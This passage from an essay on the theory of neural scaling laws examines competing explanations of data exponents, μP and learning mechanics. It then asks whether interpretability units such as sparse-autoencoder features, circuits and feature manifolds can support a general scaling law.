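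5. If the network makes nearly the best use of the context available to it, its reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

The team measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325 for a collection of simple stories. At these values, doubling the usable context takes 2^1.76 ≈ 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 20%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 43 times as much text.

Step 5 assumes that networks learn quickly within the usable context. If the extra loss from poor use of this context instead shrinks only as D^−δ, the data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). When δ is smaller, the network keeps gaining access to longer contexts before it has learned to use the shorter ones well, and β and γ no longer determine the exponent.

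### Predicted and observed exponents

The team tested the theory on TinyStories, which contains short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure β. Counting does not work for γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million two-token contexts and 550 billion three-token contexts. The team therefore trained language models and used their loss with n tokens of context as an upper bound on the entropy. As the amount of training text grew, the losses for short contexts converged to a stable curve, and γ is the slope of that curve on log-log axes.

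| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest amounts of text | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, eight smallest | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, twelve smallest | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

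The observed exponents come from transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with about 98 million parameters. The team tuned training separately for each amount of text and also tried larger models, so that only the supply of text would limit the loss. The predictions overlap with the observations, and the exponent is higher for TinyStories, as predicted. On TinyStories, the observed exponent declines as the fit includes larger amounts of text. This is consistent with the theory, because a model with a fixed maximum context length eventually cannot use any more context.

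The loss at each context length is a more demanding test. On TinyStories, the learning curve for 16 tokens of context should match the curve for 4 tokens if we multiply its losses by 4^0.325 (about 1.6) and divide its amounts of text by 4^1.76 (about 11.5). When rescaled this way, the curves for all context lengths approximately coincided.

LLaMA-architecture models were an exception. On TinyStories, their curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured range. With that β, the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It shows that the predicted exponent can match the observed one even when the curves line up best at a different β from the one used in the prediction.

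The team also tested the fast-learning assumption. For each context length up to 12 tokens, they looked only at training sets at least ten times larger than the theory requires to detect correlations at that distance, so any further improvement should come from better use of context that was already available. At every length, the loss approached its limit faster than D^−0.185. They ran this check on one GPT-2-style model and one dataset. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

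The measurement of γ is less secure than its small error margins suggest, mainly because the WikiText estimate uses only the first three points of the entropy curve, as the others had not clearly converged. Circularity is a less serious concern because, although γ is measured from trained models, it describes how loss varies with context in a single well-trained model, whereas the data exponent describes how loss varies with the amount of training text. Mamba, which is not a transformer, also gave consistent results, as did a method that looks up matching sequences in the text instead of training a network.

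Other measurements raise doubts about the power law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a different theory to the same kind of entropy curve and reports excellent fits in most cases. In Qwen and Llama models, though, the entropy at first fell faster than a power law, and Cagnetta and colleagues take γ from this initial decline. Correlations in WikiText also decay in two stages rather than following a single power law, and the team used only the first stage, up to about 32 tokens.

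The derivation also explains one power law by assuming two others. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the two assumed laws come from the nested structure of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Artificial grammars with this structure produce both laws, but nobody has derived the measured values of β and γ for English.

Even with the largest training sets in these experiments, only a few tens of tokens of context were usable. Companies train models on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and it is unknown whether usable context still limits the loss at that scale.

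### Whether the exponent depends on the text

The exponents of 0.19 on TinyStories and 0.14 on WikiText are about half the value of 1/3 that Liu and Gore predict for ordinary language models. With an exponent of 1/3, halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much text, compared with 43 times on TinyStories and about 140 times on WikiText. Both groups use the term "universality class", but with different meanings. For Cagnetta and colleagues, architectures in the same class share an exponent on any given text, but that exponent changes with the text. For Liu and Gore, changing the text mainly changes the coefficient.

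Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right, but about different stages of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the outputs become sharply peaked and the one-third law applies. They report that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early training of language models, and that the loss later falls more steeply.

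This reconciliation has a logical problem, because the two theories describe different quantities. Liu and colleagues distinguish a "static" view, which concerns the best loss achievable from a fixed amount of text with as many training steps as necessary, from a "dynamic" view, which concerns the loss during a single pass. Cagnetta and colleagues take the static view. A single pass over D tokens cannot reach a lower loss than the best possible training on the same tokens. But if the best achievable loss falls only as D^−0.185 and the single-pass loss falls as D^(−1/3) towards the same floor, the single-pass loss must eventually drop below the best achievable loss.

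The steeper law can therefore persist only if the exponent set by the text also rises. This would happen if correlations decayed more slowly at longer distances, but β would have to fall to about 0.49 for TinyStories and 0.40 for WikiText.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* objects that the analysis by Cagnetta and colleagues ignores irreducible loss, as Kaplan's did. Ignoring it makes the apparent exponent equal to the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If about 45% of the loss on TinyStories and 58% of the loss on WikiText were irreducible, the true exponent would be one third for both datasets.

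The formula γ/(2β) would still have matched the observations in that case, because leaving out the floor lowers γ and the data exponent by the same factor, provided both are estimated from the same range of losses. The match is therefore decent evidence that usable context limits the loss, but the difference between the two texts does not yet count against a universal exponent.

An artificial language would remove this ambiguity, because researchers can calculate its irreducible loss. They already have grammars in which they can vary β and γ independently. Suppose they created three languages with different values of γ/(2β) and trained the same large transformer on each, using fresh text throughout and continuing long after the outputs had become peaked. The hypotheses predict different exponents:

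| Hypothesis | γ/(2β) = 0.15 | γ/(2β) = 0.33 | γ/(2β) = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text sets the exponent | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The exponent is universal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The text sets it early, softmax late | 0.15, rising to 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60, falling to 0.33 |
| Both limits apply and the slower one dominates | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The one-third law would give the exponent for data only if the learning rate and batch size stayed constant. The law is about optimisation time, which is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Liu and Gore note that developers usually increase the batch size with the amount of text. The text then grows somewhat faster than optimisation time, which lowers the apparent data exponent.

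The models trained on TinyStories could already partly answer this question. Simple stories are presumably easier to predict than web pages, so these models' outputs should have become peaked fairly early. If the models were well inside the peaked regime and their exponent was still below one third after subtracting a floor, the explanation by stages of training would fail.

### A regularity that theory predicted first

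Both theories of the data exponent try to explain curves that researchers had already measured. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, went in the other direction. It is a rule for setting initial weights and learning rates as networks become wider, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by studying infinitely wide networks. A rough calculation shows where the rule comes from. Take a unit that adds up m inputs, each of size about 1 and multiplied by its own weight:

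1. Before training, the weights are random and have a typical size of 1/√m. The m terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the total has a size of about √m × 1/√m = 1, whatever the width.
2. A training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, with each change pushing the total in the same direction. These changes do not cancel. If every weight moves by η, the total changes by about mη.
3. For a step to have the same effect at every width, η must therefore be proportional to 1/m.

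The optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so the learning rate for these weights should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the learning rate at a width of 8,192 should be 0.000125. The last layer needs a separate correction, with initial weights proportional to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

Simon and colleagues explain that every scaling rule under which training neither explodes nor stalls leads to one of two limits. The features in the hidden layers stay frozen during training in the first limit and keep changing in the second, which μP produces. Since networks need to learn features for most tasks, the theory supports using μP. It also predicts that the best learning rate, once corrected for width, will stay the same as networks grow.

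Experiments with transformers confirmed this. Under the standard rule, the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider, while under μP it barely changed. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes infinitely wide networks and real networks are far from that limit. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the weights and updates largely determine the best settings, and that these statistics change little as width grows beyond a moderate size.

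μP does not predict a scaling exponent, but it affects how researchers should measure one. If they use the same learning rate at every width, the larger models may be badly tuned, and the loss will appear to fall too slowly with size. Barkeshli and colleagues used μP in the experiments that gave the higher of their two parameter exponents for web text, though other settings differed too.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

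Simon and colleagues cite μP as evidence that a theory of training is emerging. They want learning mechanics to start from first principles, make precise mathematical statements and predict simple measurements. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, and be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops applying.

The field is far from meeting this standard for scaling laws. Predicting the exponents in advance is one of the ten open problems on their list, and they mention the work on text statistics as recent progress towards it.

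They also propose a general explanation of why size matters, called the Discretization Hypothesis. A finite network may approximate an infinitely wide and deep one, and adding parameters may reduce the approximation error, much as dividing the atmosphere into smaller cells reduces the error of a weather simulation. Part of a scaling law would then describe how fast this error shrinks. A benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis. The infinite limit is not enough to derive a scaling law, because an infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly. Theorists therefore have to let the network and the dataset grow together.

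Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three levels to be necessary, because a theory of training statistics is too low-level to explain what a feature means.

They think theory should give interpretability researchers two things. The first is a precise account of when the field's working assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions, that features can be located in particular components, that only a few are active at once, and that complex computations consist of simpler parts. The second is an explanation of why training produces the mechanisms that researchers find, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do.

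In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain and shows how they depend on the structure of the data. Induction heads and the Fourier circuit for modular addition have both led to mathematical derivations, but the expected benefits of theory for interpretability have mostly not yet appeared.

Critics of learning mechanics object that it mostly explains regularities after experimenters have found them. One of its best results fits this description. Experiments first showed that when researchers train a network on the full dataset at every step, with a learning rate of η, the sharpest curvature of the loss surface rises to about 2/η and stays there. That value marks the limit of stability. In a bowl with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the steps overshoot further and further once s exceeds 2/η. Theorists later worked out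 why real networks hover at this limit instead of diverging, and their equations now predict the path of training closely.

An explanation developed after a scaling law has been measured can still be correct, as Newton's explanation of Kepler's law was. But it is weaker evidence for a theory than a successful prediction, because theorists can choose their assumptions to fit a result they already know.

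The critics also see little practical benefit. They accept μP as an exception but point out that engineers could have found the rule by experiment or with a short calculation like the one above. By contrast, the toy models of superposition used simpler mathematics and led to sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use widely.

Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts of deep learning are already useful without a complete theory of language models. Their examples include new optimisers, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and empirical scaling laws. The scaling laws are a less convincing example because researchers found them by fitting curves. I would not dismiss the whole programme on this evidence, but μP is the only example here where a theory of training predicted a new regularity that engineers then adopted.

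Another objection is that the missing theory is a theory of data. Quite different architectures often perform about equally well on the same task, which suggests that the data explains their success. No method can generalise well on completely arbitrary data, so networks must be exploiting structure that real datasets share. Networks can also memorise random labels, which contain nothing general to learn. A theory of training that ignores the data therefore cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on real data but not when trained on random labels.

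Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. The work on text statistics supports this view. It is the strongest example of a data-centred theory, since its formula gives the exponent from two properties of a text, but the formula applies only to architectures that learn quickly within the usable context. A shallow network trained on the same text should have a lower exponent.

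Architecture can also reduce the amount of data needed. On some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks need less than the theory would suggest because they apply the same operation at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues take this as a hint that some undiscovered architecture might have a higher exponent on natural language too. A theory of data alone could not predict which architectures have which exponent.

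### What only internal measurements could check

None of these derivations uses a circuit or a named feature. The text-statistics theory uses counts of token pairs and the losses of trained models, and μP uses only the typical sizes of weights and activations. Researchers can therefore derive a scaling law without interpretability, but they may still have to look inside a network to check whether the derivation describes what happens there.

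Liu and colleagues first attributed the one-third law to the output softmax, but the loss curve alone can't show whether a softmax in an attention head is responsible instead. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* compares the two kinds of softmax in Pythia models. Late in training, the spread of the output logits had stopped growing, while the spread in some attention heads kept growing with an exponent close to one third.

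The same researchers then trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to match the logits of a trained copy, using squared error. This removes the output softmax from the loss, so training should have converged much faster if the softmax had been the only bottleneck. The output logits did level off, but some attention heads kept growing at about the predicted rate, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of one third. The researchers therefore revised their account of the mechanism but kept the exponent. The new account may also explain why the loss of the Pythia models kept falling after their output logits had stopped spreading out.

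These experiments required access to the network's internal values but did not require interpreting any features. The same is true of μP. Its second step assumes that weight changes add up in a coordinated way, which researchers can check by measuring how much each layer's activations change at different widths.

Testing the theory of usable context may require interpretability in the fuller sense. Researchers can measure how far back a model uses context by replacing distant tokens and recording the change in its loss, but this does not show why those tokens became useful. According to the theory, a model starts to use distant tokens once it has seen enough text to detect correlations at that distance. Induction heads could also explain their use, because they copy repeated sequences from anywhere in the context, even in random text where no two tokens are reliably correlated. A network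 that has learned to copy over short distances might copy over long ones without more data.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train models on increasing amounts of TinyStories, identify the induction heads in each model, and measure the usable context with and without those heads. If correlations set the limit, doubling the usable context should take about 3.4 times as much text, with or without the heads. If copying matters more, the usable context should jump when induction heads form and shrink sharply when researchers remove them.

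## Whether the units found inside networks can support a general law

The units to be counted are skills in the quanta hypothesis and features in the superposition account. To test either one directly, researchers have to find these units inside a network and agree on where one ends and the next begins. Their main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, which has scaling laws of its own.

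### How the error of a sparse autoencoder shrinks

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million entries on the activations of GPT-4. Instead of penalising large strengths, the OpenAI team kept the k strongest entries for each token and set the rest to zero. They measured the error relative to always guessing the average activation. For a dictionary of n entries with 50 active at once, their fitted formula becomes

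error = 1.68/n^0.181 + 0.19

A dictionary of a million entries would leave 33% of the variance unexplained, and one of 16 million would leave 27%. Only part of the unexplained variance shrinks as the dictionary grows, and halving that part takes about 46 times as many entries. Larger dictionaries also need more training text, roughly in proportion to n^0.65, where n is the number of entries, and each token takes more compute to process. The halving therefore takes about 550 times as much compute.

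The floor of 0.19 means that even an unlimited dictionary would miss about a fifth of the variance. Allowing 128 active entries lowers the floor only to 0.18, although the exponent rises to 0.22. Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether there would be a floor. They suggested that the activations might contain noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions does not capture.

Replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-entry dictionary's reconstruction shows how much the error matters. The resulting loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction would score well on that measure, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage.

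The 10% figure is the relevant one for explaining a scaling law, because it means that replacing one layer's activations raises the loss by as much as the last tenfold increase in compute lowered it. The information lost is not necessarily what the extra compute added, but the method's error is as large as the effect researchers want to use it to explain.

### Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts

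In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 entries active per token on average. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries.

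The team then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entries. Usually only the common concepts did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own entry when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

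This order resembles the one predicted by the quanta hypothesis, in which networks learn the most frequently used skills first. But it is the order in which dictionaries of different sizes cover one finished model, which may differ from the order in which models of different sizes learn. The dictionaries' training text also closely resembled the model's own, so the team could not tell whether a concept was missing because it was rare in the model's training text or because it was rare in the dictionary's. A dictionary can also capture a concept without a separate entry for it. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

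### Why the entries may not be natural units

The 1-million-entry dictionary had one entry for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had entries about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one. As a dictionary grows, it therefore gains both new discoveries and finer divisions of old ones, and we can't tell from the number of entries how many of each there are.

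Dividing features more finely does not lead to a final set of smallest parts. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the dictionary directions of the first, can split those directions further. It split a direction for Einstein, for example, into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. The features found also vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which independently trained dictionaries had different individual features, although those features occupied reproducible subspaces.

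A sensible label is also weak evidence that a feature is part of anything the network has learned to compute. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because text itself is structured. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and an automated labeller can easily describe it.

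Interventions give better evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and asked whether John feels sad or happy. Removing either the feature for wanting to be alone or the one for sadness reduced the preference for "sad" more than removing any other active feature. These features matter to the answer, but a different way of dividing the same activations into features might have passed the same test.

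### A circuit that measures line length

The clearest example of this ambiguity is a circuit that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model that predicts text with a maximum line width has to predict when a new line starts. Its input tokens do not come with character counts, so it has to learn to count characters. In one test prompt, the lines were 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42. The next word needed 10 characters and only 8 were left, so the correct next token was a line break.

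The model solves the problem in four stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains. Each adds a partial estimate based on the number and length of recent tokens.
2. Other heads measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way.
3. A third group compares the two quantities to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare that estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write.

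When the Anthropic team averaged the activations for every character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The network therefore does not store the count as a single number.

A curve makes the comparison in the third stage possible. Attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the count c and the width w were single numbers, a head could only compute something proportional to c × w, which has no peak near the end of a line. If they are instead points on a circle, at angles cθ and wθ, and the head turns the first point by a further eθ, the result is cos((w − c − e)θ), which is largest when exactly e characters remain. The real heads do something similar with the six-dimensional curve. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model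 combines several heads with different offsets.

The team confirmed the account with interventions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line. The team also created an illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted the prediction of a line break. These characters mark positions in lists of changes to computer code, and some of the counting heads attend to them, so inserting them diverted those heads' attention. Most of the 180 character pairs the team tried had only a moderate effect.

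This is a thorough explanation of one behaviour, but it does not settle how many units the character count contains. Ten features in the team's dictionary of 10 million covered the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. We could equally count one curve, six dimensions or 150 distinguishable positions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the curve only by using the features as a guide, but describing the circuit feature by feature made it needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax".

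### How curved features could distort a growing dictionary

If a dictionary can always cover a curve with more entries, a larger one might spend its capacity on curves it has already found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen by adapting the part of Brill's model that divides a network's capacity among separate manifolds:

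1. Rank the features by frequency, and let feature i occur with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If the dictionary gives it n entries, its remaining error is n^−β.
2. In the best allocation, one more entry would reduce the total error equally wherever it went. Feature i then receives a number of entries proportional to i^−g, where g = (1+α)/(1+β).
3. If β is larger than α, g is below 1. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N, and the total error falls as N^−α.
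4. If β is smaller than α, g is above 1, and the most common features absorb nearly all the entries. The number of features found grows only as N^(1/g), and the error falls as N^−β.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature was enough to cause the problem. It was the most common feature and all the others were discrete, yet a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The error follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth scaling curve does not show that a dictionary is finding new features at a steady rate.

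Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real models. On artificial data, the problem appeared or disappeared depending on the shape of the feature. Points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the error kept falling up to at least 10,000 entries. But when the strength of the feature also varied, as it probably does in language models, the error stopped falling after about two entries per dimension.

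They also tried to estimate α from how often entries in two published dictionaries activate. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define this power as −(1+α), so α would be negative and the dictionaries would be in the harmless case. Even this corrected reading assumes that each entry corresponds to one feature, which is the point in dispute.

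Other observations are mildly reassuring. If a dictionary were covering a curve finely, many of its entries would point in almost the same direction, and Michaud and colleagues found few such entries in a Gemma 2 model from Google. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in much the same way, although some features split, for example into features that respond to the same count but respond most strongly at different line widths.

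Curvature may also explain part of the floor in the dictionary scaling law. A few active entries can only produce points on a flat patch, and the gap between that patch and a curved surface grows with the surface's curvature and with the square of the distance. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained in the largest dictionary, at 51% against 23% for dimension. Dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

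They then analysed 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The scaling exponent varied from layer to layer, and in the larger model the curvature of the activations alone predicted 87% of the variation at layers left out of the fit. Part of the variation probably comes from ignoring a floor, which makes an exponent look too small. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes, too few to fit a floor. At the six layers where they could fit one, the floor was higher where dimension and curvature were higher. The exponent of a dictionary scaling law therefore depends on the shape of the activations at one layer, so we can't read it as a count of features in the whole model.

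### Two exact explanations of the same network

Two different explanations of the same network can both be exactly right, and better dictionaries would not solve this deeper problem. For example, a network can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
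|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. On another, it computes "A or B", which is h₁ − h₂, and subtracts "A and B", which is h₂. Both readings match the activations and the output for every input. Interventions cannot distinguish them, because the combination of neurons to change depends on the reading. On the second reading, for example, a researcher would alter only "A and B" by changing h₁ and h₂ by the same amount.

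Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this problem is widespread in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They searched for circuits and then for interpretations of each one, and they also started with algorithms and searched the network for them. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

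An explanation may not always need to be unique, since one that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. That standard would suit someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes. It is less helpful for a scaling law that depends on the number of mechanisms, because equally good explanations can contain different numbers of them. A law could avoid this problem by using a quantity that all the good explanations share, such as the dimension of the subspace involved, but nobody has proposed such a law for the loss.

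Parameter decomposition is meant to make the choice of units less arbitrary by dividing a network's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others introduced it in 2025. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. Adding up to the original weights is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, because it leaves no part of the network as unexplained error. A component is also closer to a mechanism than a direction in the activations is, since it acts on its input. In the first experiments, the method recovered known mechanisms from toy networks, including one with superposition. But researchers still have to decide how much simplicity is worth an extra active component, and that decision can affect how many components they find.

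Hu and colleagues propose a procedure instead of a new unit. They first ask how far a result depends on how researchers measured it, and then set out five principles. They say researchers should treat the unit as a hypothesis, check that the network uses the information found in it, establish what each component does, and work out how the components depend on one another. Researchers should also look for what stays the same when conditions change, and reconsider the unit if necessary.

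An experiment on mice shows how researchers can work out such dependencies. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of a planning region in its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have established by silencing one half alone.

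Looking for what stays the same across networks matters most for a scaling law, because such a law compares networks of different sizes. A general law may be possible even if the smallest units are arbitrary, as long as something at a higher level stays the same.

### What persists as models grow

Algorithms appear to persist across model sizes more consistently than the components that carry them out. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found similar algorithms at different sizes but different attention heads. Induction heads also appear in models of very different sizes. Line breaking is found in both small and large models. Gradient clustering identified it in the smallest Pythia model, and Gurnee and colleagues explained it in Claude years later. But *Chasing the Counting Manifold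 in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-length analysis on other models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

These examples are biased towards what small models can already do, because researchers can compare circuits across sizes only if every model shows the behaviour. A scaling law, however, depends on what changes with size. The most direct evidence of those changes comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on a series of models built like GPT-4. With 32 active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Larger models may have more features in total, or they may have more active at once, in which case a limit of 32 would leave out more of the active features.

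Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable, reports the opposite trend for its own models in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026). The company labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and added a module that divides the model's activations into labelled concepts, concepts the model learns without labels, and a remainder. It measured how accurately the module detects concepts, how well it separates labelled concepts from unlabelled ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the concepts match their human labels. All four improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more data improved the match with human labels. A formula with separate terms for parameters and data, like Chinchilla's, explained 62% to 94% of the variation.

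Guide Labs trained these models to have the properties it measured, so the improvement does not suggest that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. It does suggest that developers could build countable units into a model. The labelled concepts would still be of limited use for explaining a scaling law, because the list is the same for every model. Anything that only larger models learn would have to appear among the discovered concepts or in the remainder.

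### The disentangled model and the cost of finding its parts

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network with superposition imitates a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. In a 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud asks how this imaginary larger network, the "disentangled model", changes as the real one grows. There are three main possibilities, with very different consequences for finding mechanisms.

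The first is that scale adds ever rarer parts, as the quanta hypothesis assumes. Everything researchers learned about a small model would remain true of a large one, but the new parts would take much more compute to find. If the frequency of the kth most common part falls as k^−1.34, finding ten times as many parts takes a dictionary ten times as large. It also takes 22 times as much text for the rarest parts to appear as many times as before, so the compute rises about 220-fold. Templeton and colleagues assume that the text needed grows in proportion to the number of features, which would make the increase 100-fold. A scaling law would not require a complete list, because researchers could use a sample of parts to estimate how quickly the frequencies fall, if they could agree on what counts as a part.

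Alternatively, larger models may replace the mechanisms of smaller ones. Something similar happened during training in the modular-addition network, where a circuit using five frequencies replaced thousands of memorised answers. If increasing model size has the same effect, researchers would have to compile a new list of mechanisms at each size. This might not get harder every time, since one general mechanism can be simpler to describe than the many special cases it replaces. But the quanta model's derivation of the exponent would fail, because the loss would no longer depend on how far a model had progressed down a single list.

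The third possibility is that larger models gain parts that are useful all the time but too difficult for smaller models to learn. Ordinary text would then be full of examples, and a moderately sized dictionary might be enough. Most of the work would be in understanding the parts. Even counting characters, which small models can learn to do, takes many attention heads spread over several layers. The exponent would depend on how difficulty is distributed among the parts, and researchers cannot measure that by counting how often a feature is active.
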